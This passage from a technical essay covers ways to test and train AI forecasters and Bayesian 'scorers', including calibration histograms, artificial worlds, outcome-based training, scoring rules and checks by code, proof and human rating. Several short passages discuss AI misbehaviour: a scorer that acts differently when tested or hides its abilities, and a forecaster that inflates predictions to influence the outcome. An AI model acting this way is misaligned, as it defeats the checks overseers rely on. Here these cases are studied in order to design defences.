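| High at both ends | Posteriors too narrow, or samples that depend on each other |
| High in the middle | Posteriors too wide |
| Higher towards 9 | Samples too low on average |
| Higher towards 0 | Samples too high on average |

The earlier scorer assumes that thermometer readings scatter by 1 degree when they really scatter by 3. With a wide prior, about 63% of its counts would be 0 or 9, instead of 20%. Talts and colleagues produced the same excess of extreme counts by drawing true values from a prior ten times as wide as the one their program assumed. They ran 10,000 simulations with 100 samples each, a typical amount of computation for this method.

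A system with serious faults can still produce a flat histogram. The best-known example is a system that ignores the observations and returns the prior. If it assigns a probability of 0.50 to a faulty thermostat in every bakery, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of the thermostats are faulty.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed how to catch this. The program ranks the unknown and also a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood. In the bakery, it can compare the likelihood of the true explanation with that of one sampled by the system. When the two explanations differ, the true one has the higher likelihood half the time if the system samples from the exact posterior, and 70% of the time if it ignores the data. The method also breaks ties at random, so it works for lists of explanations, where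 the sample and the truth are often the same.

An error is harder to catch when the scorer and the simulating program share it. If the program simulates batches with the scorer's own 45% failure rate, the scorer's average probability for the thermostat is 0.50, as it should be, and the scorer passes the test. If the program uses the experimenter's 30%, the average is only 0.30 and the scorer fails. So a test whose simulated data come from the scorer, or from a related language model, checks the calculation but does not remove the circularity.

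Modrák and colleagues add that the method cannot detect a mismatch between the simulation and real data, and that a failure does not show which component is wrong.

### Replacing one part at a time

In a small enough world, the experimenter has exact versions of the prior, the likelihood and the sampler, and can swap them in separately. Suppose a system has three faults. Its prior for the thermostat is 0.40 instead of 0.50, it uses the 45% failure rate, and its sampler writes the thermostat explanation half as often, relative to the yeast, as the scores require. After six failures in 20 batches:

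| Version of the system | Probability of the thermostat | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.19 | |
| With the exact prior | 0.25 | 0.41 nats |
| With the exact likelihood | 0.37 | 0.94 nats |
| With the exact sampler | 0.31 | 0.69 nats |
| With all three | 0.64 | 2.04 nats |

The likelihood causes the most error here, so developers should fix it first. The gains from fixing each of the three errors add up exactly in log odds, because each error multiplies the odds. In practice, developers have to retrain the sampler after changing the score, which may change the sampler's own error.

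Replacing a part can also make the answer worse if two errors had been canceling. For example, an incorrect prior of 0.72 would cancel the effect of the wrong failure rate after six failures, so the system would output the correct 0.64. After five failures, it would output 0.35 instead of 0.51. Varying the observations is therefore as important as replacing the parts.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* applies part-by-part replacement to a language model. The model's task, described below, is to infer a traveler's preferences and recommend flights. The researchers read each model's beliefs about the traveler from its activations and gave them to an exact program, which chose the flight. A model trained to imitate Bayesian recommendations used its beliefs about as well as the program did, so its performance was limited by the beliefs themselves.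 A model trained on correct answers had more information than it used in its recommendations. Copying the first model's beliefs into this one improved it, but not to the first model's level, so it had worse beliefs and also used them less well.

Some designs keep an exact part permanently. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a fixed distribution defines the prior over programs, and a language model only proposes candidates. A poor language model makes the search less efficient but does not change the posterior the search is meant to approximate.

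### Results from worlds with known answers

An early test of this kind examined the sampler alone. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs, diagrams of arrows from causes to effects. The network starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, and a mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop. A program, rather than a learned scorer, computes the reward from a fixed prior and the data.

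A program can score all 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five variables, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to score individually. On small graphs, Deleu and colleagues found that their GFlowNet sampler approximated the exact posterior accurately. This is evidence that a GFlowNet can reproduce a score, but it doesn't show whether a language model's score is right.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested whether a network can carry out the whole inference. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks with a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorize. The transformers matched the exact posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of the same size failed badly.

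*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extended this to choosing between kinds of explanation. A rule either shifts each of 16 numbers by the same amount, wrapping around at the end, or is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first observed pair fits both kinds equally well. After that, a shift predicts each result exactly, while an arbitrary mapping gives the second result a probability of 1/15 and the third 1/14. Three pairs that fit a shift therefore favor it by 15 × 14 = 210 to 1, which gives it a posterior probability of 0.995 if the two kinds started out equally likely. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to make this choice nearly correctly. On similar tasks, leading general-purpose models moved in the right direction, but their calibration error was roughly 55 times that of the specially trained network. That figure is rough because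 the researchers could see only a few of the large models' token probabilities.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a world closer to ordinary language. A simulated traveler has one of 624 possible sets of preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveler chose. An exact Bayesian program starts with all 624 sets equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. The table gives accuracy after five rounds; random guessing would score 33%.

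| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the exact program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The exact program scored 81%. The models learned more from its guesses than from the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in early rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because the program's guesses reflect what the evidence supports so far, whereas a correct answer in the first round trains a model to make a choice it could not have inferred.

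These models are small and old by now, but the result matters for designing scorers. An exact posterior from an artificial world can be used for training as well as testing. Dixon used one to train a correction to string probabilities. On new cases from the same controlled design, sets meant to contain the answer 90% of the time did so 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other.

*BoxingGym*, by Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), contains ten simulated worlds from fields such as psychology and ecology. A language model runs up to ten experiments, predicts new results and writes an explanation. A second model, which hasn't seen the experiments, then uses the explanation to make its own predictions. The second model did worse than the first, so the explanations left out part of what the first had learned. More experiments usually reduced errors, but they increased errors in a world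 about choosing between immediate and delayed rewards. Giving the models tools for fitting statistical models did not reliably help, partly because the language models chose overly simple formulas.

In the more recent *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna proposes scientific models, while a program estimates how well each explains the data and picks the next experiment. One test set contains 57 simulated chemical reactions. The table shows the error in the predicted reaction rate for three of them after 15 experiments. An error of up to 0.05 counts as a pass.

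| True law | Murphy's system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple saturation | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Saturation with an inhibitor and temperature effects | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Power law | 0.115 | 0.018 |

The rival fitted a power law to each of the last two reactions, which worked only where the true law was a power law. Murphy's system proposed a saturation formula for the last reaction and failed. A system's average score can therefore depend heavily on which kinds of law the experimenter chose for the test. On the second reaction, Murphy's system passed with a formula that multiplied the true law by unnecessary factors, so it predicted well without finding the exact explanation.

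### Why success may not carry over

An artificial world tests how a system reasons from evidence, but not whether it is right about the real world, because the experimenter invented the facts. A scorer might learn the simulated failure rates perfectly and still wrongly predict that real thermostats ruin 45% of batches. Failure is more informative than success, because a system that cannot reach the right posterior with two explanations and clean records is unlikely to do so with thousands of explanations and messy records. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly accepts that networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but denies that this automatically carries over to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

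Four features make most artificial worlds easier than the real one, and experimenters can remove each of them.

The true explanation is usually among the candidates. An experimenter can leave it out by letting damp flour ruin 70% of batches on rainy days and none on dry days, while the system's list contains only the thermostat and the yeast. Suppose seven of ten rainy-day batches fail and none of ten dry-day batches do. A system that only compares the listed explanations gives the thermostat 0.75. But if the weather made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling on rainy days would be about 1 in 650. A good system should notice this and look for another explanation. Murphy's system does something similar when its best current candidate predicts badly, by asking the language model for new ones. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) applies the same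 idea to simulation-based calibration. It simulates data from a process that deliberately differs from the fitted model and measures how uneven the histogram becomes.

Simulated data are also free of recording errors. Suppose the baker records 10% of results wrongly, both failures as successes and successes as failures. A faulty thermostat then produces 34% recorded failures and old yeast 26%. Six recorded failures in 20 favor neither explanation, and the exact posterior for the thermostat is 0.50 instead of 0.64. The program that computes the exact posterior has to account for the recording errors, or it will mark the right answer as wrong.

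In the flight task from *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, making one of the traveler's choices random did not significantly reduce the models' agreement with the exact program, but making three random did. Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 real people, which often contradicted their stated preferences. On these choices, the models trained on the program's guesses did better than the program itself, whose posterior was exact only for travelers who always follow their preferences.

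A small vocabulary can make a task much easier. The transformer that learned to recognize shifts saw ordinary numbers. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, it failed completely, even though each sequence began with a key to the symbols' order. A network with 112 times as many parameters failed too. It succeeded when the symbols' meanings stayed fixed. So a network can perform the right inference in one notation and not in another, even though the exact posterior is the same in both.

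*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses a larger artificial language with 1,024 words, in which each word depends on the previous 16 and a formula gives every probability exactly. By design, a small network can represent this language perfectly, but there is no such guarantee for English. Experimenters could get closer to English by presenting the same simulated bakery as a table of numbers, as fixed sentences and as varied emails from staff. The facts and the exact posterior stay the same, so any increase in error comes from the language. If a language model writes the emails, someone has to check that it has not added or removed evidence.

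Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and answer differently, even if it isn't being strategic. It may apply Bayes' rule to a question that looks like a textbook exercise but guess when the same facts appear in a baker's complaint. Familiar subjects can also mislead it. In *BoxingGym*, models often did better when Gandhi and colleagues hid what the numbers referred to, partly because the models otherwise failed to revise strong assumptions about the subject.

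*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) rules out memorization by generating a new artificial language for every training sequence. But such a strange world is easy to identify as artificial. If a scorer might behave differently when tested, experimenters could instead mix records from simulated bakeries with real records in the same format, then check whether the model can tell them apart. This check isn't conclusive, because a strategic scorer could hide its ability to do so.

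Even a carefully built simulation may need correcting with real data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tested networks trained only on simulations against separate calibration data. Their histograms were clearly uneven on a simple task, while methods that also used 1,000 calibration examples produced nearly flat ones. On another task, no method produced a nearly flat histogram, even with all 1,000 examples.

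## Training and checking against predictions that come true or fail

Real batches, unlike simulated ones, can reveal that a failure rate for faulty thermostats is wrong. If a scorer forecasts tomorrow's batch and the batch then fails, the result comes from the oven rather than the scorer, so it provides an external check on a claim about the real world.

### Scoring a forecast

Weighted by their posteriors, the thermostat and yeast explanations give the next batch a 26% chance of failing, as before. A scoring rule turns this forecast and the result into a score. The rule is strictly proper if, for an event with probability q, the forecast p = q has a better expected score than any other forecast. Stating one's real probability is then the best policy. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper:

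score = log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier score, (p − y)², is also strictly proper. Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. The table gives the average results if 26% of batches fail.

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
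|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.260 | 0.26 |
| 10% | −0.68 | 0.218 | 0.31 |
| 26% | −0.57 | 0.192 | 0.38 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Training on the absolute error would teach a scorer to give every batch a 0% chance of failing.

### From the outcome back to the likelihoods

Let R(z) again be the prior times the likelihood of explanation z. If the next batch fails, a small increase in log R(z) changes the log score of the forecast by that increase times:

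(posterior of z after the failure) − (posterior of z before it)

A failed batch would raise the thermostat explanation's posterior from 0.64 to 0.73, so training would raise its score with a strength of 0.09 and lower the yeast explanation's score with the same strength. A successful batch has the opposite effect, with a strength of 0.03. Successes are about three times as common as failures, so these effects cancel on average if the forecast is calibrated.

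Each outcome corrects an individual explanation less as the number of explanations grows. If two equally probable explanations predict a 30% and a 20% chance of failure, a failure changes the posterior probability of each by 0.10. With 100 equally probable explanations, half predicting 30% and half 20%, it changes each by 0.002.

A missed forecast also doesn't show which number was wrong. The scorer that assigns a 45% failure rate to faulty thermostats forecasts a 30% chance of failure for the next batch, when the correct forecast is 26%. Training could correct the failure rate to 30%, which brings the thermostat's posterior to the correct 0.64. Or it could keep the wrong rate and lower the thermostat's prior from 0.50 to 0.33, which also corrects the forecast but gives a posterior of 0.26. Data from other bakeries can distinguish these two changes. After ten failures in 20 batches, the first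 gives a forecast of 29% and the second 44%.

Even with varied questions, this kind of correction needs a lot of data. Forecasting 30% instead of 26% adds an average of about 0.0035 nats of loss per batch, so it takes about 290 such forecasts to add one nat. If someone found the actual cause in the same bakeries, the scorer's wrong posterior would add 0.11 nats each time, about 30 times as much.

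### Training on resolved events

Researchers have trained language models on thousands of forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, usually by letting the model reason in writing and rewarding only the final probability. The results show that training on outcomes can improve a network's forecasts. They don't show whether it also corrects the network's likelihoods, because these models don't compute a separate prior and likelihood for each explanation.

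In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model headlines from before that date and used the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts per test question.

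In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on questions generated from news. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates, so each outcome could be used to score about four forecasts. They prove that a forecaster's expected loss exceeds an ideal forecaster's by the sum of two gaps. The information gap comes from evidence the model didn't find, and the reporting gap comes from misjudging the evidence it did find. A single outcome doesn't show which gap caused a bad forecast.

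| Work | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | Model seven times as large: 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | 230, many with several options | 0.731 → 0.626 | Equal probability for every option: 0.771 |

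The last row uses a different scale, the sum of squared errors over all the options. In a further experiment with live web searches, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained a small model on about 2,100 questions. The model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256), at about 5% of the cost.

The outcomes themselves seem to account for much of the improvement. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) fine-tuned two models to prefer reasoning that had led to forecasts closer to the outcome. The models became 7–10% more accurate than copies fine-tuned in the same way with randomized outcomes.

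A proper rule does not guarantee honest forecasts if the training program rescales the scores. GRPO generates several forecasts for a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, this replaces the correct probability q(k) of each outcome k with a target proportional to:

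q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

Here σₖ is how much the scores would vary if outcome k happened, and ε is a small constant. For an improbable event, scores vary more if it happens than if it doesn't. If all the forecasts in a group are close to the correct probability of 26%, the formula gives a target of about 11%. In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, and 7.9% without it.

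Yes-or-no questions also don't require a model to come up with possibilities. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, therefore generated 52,183 questions with short free-text answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. The model gives one answer and the probability that it is right. Under a Brier-type reward, a model that gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right, and states that probability, gets an average reward of only 0.01. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average to 0.11 without changing which probability is best to state, and it reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4%. A sampler would likewise need some reward for proposing improbable explanations such as damp flour, because a score for probabilities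 alone gives it almost none.

### Models and expert forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on tournament-style questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison.

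Contests against live opponents have had similar results. Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 tournament, a team of bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals on 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with 20 points below in 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

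Many leading systems combine several language models with news searches, so it is hard to tell from their success how much training on outcomes contributes. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters also receive a strong hint, the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 442 forecasters that had done worse than this price by August and none that had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the human bettors' price, even if its own likelihoods were poor.

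### Slow resolution, leaked answers and selected questions

A forecast about next year takes a year to score, so researchers mostly use questions about events that already have known outcomes but happened after the model's training data ends. These questions stop being useful when developers switch to a newer base model whose training data includes the answers.

The answers can also leak into the questions. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. Search engines also leak answers, because websites update old pages. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend not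 to know the outcomes.

Using only resolved questions can bias the sample. Suppose 30 of 100 ovens will break down this year, evenly spread over the months, and researchers ask of each oven whether it will break down before January. By the end of June, 15 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because a question can resolve "no" only when the year ends. A model trained on those 15 would learn that ovens always break down. For their 2025 test set, Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. This does not correct bias in the choice of subjects. Prediction markets have few questions about thermostats, for example, and, as Chandak and colleagues note, too many about US politics.

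A neural network may also determine what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, a fixed language model determines each outcome from later news. This is much less circular than a scorer reviewing its own answers, because the second model has new information and is not given the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues regard its errors as noise. But if it regularly labeled announced repairs as completed, training would teach the forecaster to predict announcements.

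### Explanations that make the same forecast

Outcomes can correct the probabilities assigned to explanations only if the explanations lead to different forecasts. If old yeast and a faulty thermostat each ruined 30% of batches, the forecast chance of failure tomorrow would be 30% whatever the posterior, and neither a failure nor a success would change the posterior. A scorer could give the thermostat a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, and its forecasts would score the same however many batches were observed.

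Replacing the yeast would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose fresh yeast would lower the failure rate to 5% if old yeast is the cause, but leave it at 30% if the thermostat is faulty. Ten successful batches in a row would then favor the yeast explanation by (0.95 / 0.70)¹⁰, or about 21 to 1.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a system that only makes predictions can help design such experiments. For instance, a program could use it to predict each experiment's result under each explanation, then suggest the experiment for which the predictions differ most. The scorer influences which experiment people run, but not the result. If the scorer wrongly predicted that fresh yeast makes no difference, the program might never suggest trying fresh yeast.

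Owners tend to replace their yeast after a bad week, so bakeries that do so may have more failures than others even if fresh yeast helps. Assigning fresh yeast to bakeries at random would remove this bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* similarly distinguishes what will happen if a party wins an election from what its victory would cause. It adds that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier.

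### Claims that may never resolve

A forecast about the year 2100 can't be checked in time to train a system now, and some claims may never be checkable. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so a system can at best infer how probable they are.

Forecasts of what people do can test claims about intentions, but only indirectly. Suppose 38% of bakers refuse an oven inspection. Under one scorer, 30% of bakers are hiding a fault, 80% of those refuse, and 20% of the others do. Under a second, 60% are hiding a fault, 50% of those refuse, and 20% of the others do. Both scorers predict the 38% refusal rate, but for a baker who has just refused, the first gives a 63% chance of a hidden fault and the second gives 79%. Cases where the truth came out, such as confessions, could be used to choose between them, although bakers who confess may not be typical.

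Calibration on resolved questions should therefore carry over best to unresolved questions that depend on the same likelihoods. There is some evidence of wider transfer, as forecast training by Chandak and colleagues also improved calibration on three tests of factual and scientific knowledge. The training made the model's answers to questions about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, but nobody yet knows whether those answers are right.

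Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, despite good records on other subjects. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest an error that a good average record can hide.

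Developers can look for such errors by holding back a whole category of questions from training. For example, they could train on questions that resolve within a month and test on questions that take a year. If calibration gets worse as the time to resolution grows, they should expect it to be worse still on questions about the distant future. The test would not expose a strategic scorer, because such a scorer would most likely be accurate on questions where people can check the answers.

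### When the forecast changes the event

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the baker from the earlier example throws out the dough whenever the forecast chance of failure exceeds 50%, and discarded batches count as failures. An honest forecast of 26% has an average log score of −0.57. A forecast of 99% scores −0.01 because it leads the baker to discard the dough, which counts as a failure.

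Training on past events can't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because new forecasts can't change what has already happened. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a live stream of questions and rewards them based on real outcomes. Live training also doesn't reward influencing outcomes as long as nobody who could affect the events sees the forecasts beforehand, but people increasingly use AI forecasts to place bets and make decisions.

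Under Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training, outcomes may enter only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run:

1. The Predictor finishes training on the log of 20 batches, and the system releases a forecast of 99% for the next one.
2. The baker discards the dough. This doesn't change the current Predictor's weights.
3. Developers add records of the forecast, the discarded batch and the baker's comments to the old log.
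4. A new Predictor trains on the enlarged dataset and has to explain all of these records.

A direct reward would have reinforced the 99% forecast. The new Predictor instead reduces its loss by learning that high forecasts lead this baker to throw out dough, but each correction has to wait for another training run.

The ban on using results after release to choose between saved networks also has to cover choosing between whole designs. Developers can instead compare designs on past records left out of training, or on forecasts that stay sealed until the outcomes are known.

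The system also needs a way to choose what to release. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a forecast as an intervention and look for a number q that remains the Predictor's answer after people react to it:

q = Q(the batch fails | the system releases q)

| The baker's reaction | Forecasts that remain correct |
|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | 26% |
| Discards the dough if the forecast exceeds 50% | 26% and almost 100% |
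| Takes precautions that cut the risk to 5% if the forecast is 20% or more | None |

When several forecasts qualify, as in the second row, the scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the Predictor, chooses between them using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer forecast. When none qualifies, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest discrepancy. In the third row, that is a forecast just under 20%, which is about 6 points too low, whereas 20% is 15 points too high. Releasing a forecast is allowed to change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future, so a forecast of 99% does not count as evidence of a faulty thermostat.

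As an alternative, the 2025 version suggests forecasting for an imagined world that the system doesn't affect. The answer is then 26% in every row, but it is wrong about the real bakery if the baker reacts.

The table relies on the Predictor's estimates of how the baker would react to each forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplementing the training data with toy cases in which forecasts influence outcomes. In a real bakery, each day shows only what happens after the forecast the system released. Checking the other estimates requires an experiment, such as withholding the forecast on randomly chosen days.

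## Checks by executed code, formal proof and human judgement

Checking a forecast requires waiting for the outcome. A computer can usually run a program or check a proof much sooner, and a person can often judge an explanation within minutes. Each of these checks can replace some of the numbers the network supplies for Bayes' rule, but the network usually still influences the result.

### Running an explanation as a program

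Some explanations are precise enough to write as a program. A computer can then calculate the likelihood by running the program and comparing its output with the observations.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, did this for a game in which people see a few numbers and guess the rule behind them. A language model, now long out of date, proposed rules in English and translated each into Python. The Python code listed the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit the rule. If a rule C covers |C| numbers, an example x that fits it has the likelihood:

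P(x | C) = (1 − ε) / |C| + ε / 100

Here ε is a small allowance for examples that break the rule. If ε is close to zero, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" (7 numbers) over "even numbers" (50 numbers) by about (50/7)⁴, or 2,600 to 1.

The prior still came from a network. Ellis first used the probability a small language model gave the English sentence, then a version fitted to human judgements so that the whole system would generalize from the examples as people did. On 112 logical concepts, the fitted system explained 81% of the variance in people's answers. The unfitted prior was too sensitive to syntax to do this well. Making a prior more like people's helps only where people guess well.

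Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) also set the prior without the network in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*. For rules about numbers, each extra word in the description lowers the log prior by one nat. By that measure, the long wording of the earlier thermostat explanation scores 2 nats below the short one, compared with 8.5 nats below under string probability. The language model only proposes rules and writes the code. But in a shopping task, no Python program could determine whether a shampoo matched a customer's answers, so the likelihood "simply queries a language model".

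*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* combines an exact likelihood with an inexact prior. The prior is fixed as the language model's distribution over programs before the system requests any outputs. A candidate program has likelihood 1 if it reproduces every recorded output and 0 if it doesn't, so only the prior distinguishes between candidates that fit. The system requests the most informative outputs and stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the posterior probability. It returns a wrong program exactly when some wrong group has a higher prior than the right one and agrees with every output so far.

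This was common in tests on 1,114 Python functions. For all six models, the group with the highest prior was right far less often than its prior implied. The method still helped in most settings. With ten initial examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 41.5% accurate using the method, compared with 29.9% when it chose its own questions.

### Errors that enter through the code

A rule such as "powers of two" determines its own predictions, but "the thermostat is faulty" doesn't specify how many batches will fail, so someone has to write a figure such as 30% or 45% into any program that tests it. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes a probabilistic program for each question, and a standard algorithm computes the answer. If the model wrongly writes 45%, the algorithm will return a posterior of 0.41, which is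 wrong even though the calculation is correct. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its remaining error was small enough to be sampling noise, but the task had supplied the probabilities.

Code helps most with explanations that a network cannot work through, such as the power cuts that depend on two refrigerators and a mixer. Suppose a program predicts all 20 batches correctly, and each prediction has a 5% allowance for error. The likelihood is then 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, about 73,000 times that of the faulty thermostat explanation. If the translator misreads one of the cycles and the program gets four batches wrong, the thermostat explanation becomes 1.8 times as likely to produce the results as the program, even though the explanation being translated is true. Developers can look for such mistakes by requesting several separate translations and comparing their predictions,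 although one model may misread the same phrase every time.

A translator given the log could also copy the six failed batches into the program. There are 38,760 possible sets of six, so the list carries about 15 bits (10.6 nats) of information. A prior that counts only the words of the English description wouldn't penalize this added information. Ellis's design prevents such copying by making the program depend only on the English rule.

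The method also applies to explanations of behavior. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) represents an agent's possible decision rules as Python programs and weights them by how well they predict its recorded actions. Those records can't distinguish between programs that predict the same past actions but would act differently later.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so how convincing the proof sounds has no effect on the result. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked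 mathematics, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but the communities certified it as correct by the next day, after several independent checks.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker would also accept a proof of a weaker theorem. This is another translation problem, but a much smaller one, because experts need to examine only the statement and its definitions.

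A proof can fix a likelihood in Bayes' rule at 1 if the explanation implies the observation, or at 0 if the explanation rules it out. Proofs can also constrain the prior, since an explanation can't be more probable than anything it implies. In the earlier five-step proof sketch, the Predictor's estimates guaranteed only that the conjecture had a probability of at least 0.90. A checked proof would raise this bound to practically 1.

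Most explanations of the world only make observations more or less probable. A checker can confirm that if a faulty thermostat ruins 30% of a bakery's batches, the probability of six failures in 20 is 0.192. It can confirm just as rigorously that the probability is 0.075 if the rate is 45%. Neither proof shows which rate is true. Mathematicians agree on their axioms in advance, but the bakery's owner wants to know the failure rate, which both proofs assume.

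### People who rate the prior and the likelihood

People could supply both numbers themselves. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this called "learning the prior", and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

Her example is a set of photos labeled by dog breed, in which every husky stands on snow. New photos show huskies on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a photo with a white lower half shows a husky" fit the labeled photos equally well. A network might learn either rule, but people find the first far more plausible. The method uses that judgement:

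1. A search program proposes written instructions z for labeling photos.
2. People rate how plausible z is, and how probable each known label is given the photo and z. Networks learn to imitate these ratings, because the search needs too many of them.
3. The search looks for the z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z).
4. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and another network learns to imitate them on the rest.

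Each likelihood question concerns one photo, so nobody has to study the whole dataset. The last network works on the same kind of photos that people label, so people can keep checking samples of its answers. Barnes acknowledges that these checks could still miss rare failures.

Enough data can also outweigh the human prior. Suppose people consider the sensible rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, but the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.90. The snow rule gains 0.054 nats on the sensible rule with each photo and overtakes it after 128.

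Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan. One difficulty is that a person would need about 67 hours to read a million words of instructions at 250 words a minute, and the search has to compare many versions. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could find the relevant passages or debate them in front of a human judge. The person's rating would then depend partly on what the assistants showed them.

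Persuasive wording is a problem because the search selects whatever people rate highly. Keeping the highest-rated of 1,000 poor candidates favors the one that people overrate most, as it does with a network's scores. Barnes would keep collecting new ratings as the search moves to new instructions, which corrects the networks that imitate people's ratings but not people's own errors. Ellis's fitted prior largely avoids the problem of persuasive wording because the participants never saw the system's explanations. They judged only which further numbers belonged with the examples.

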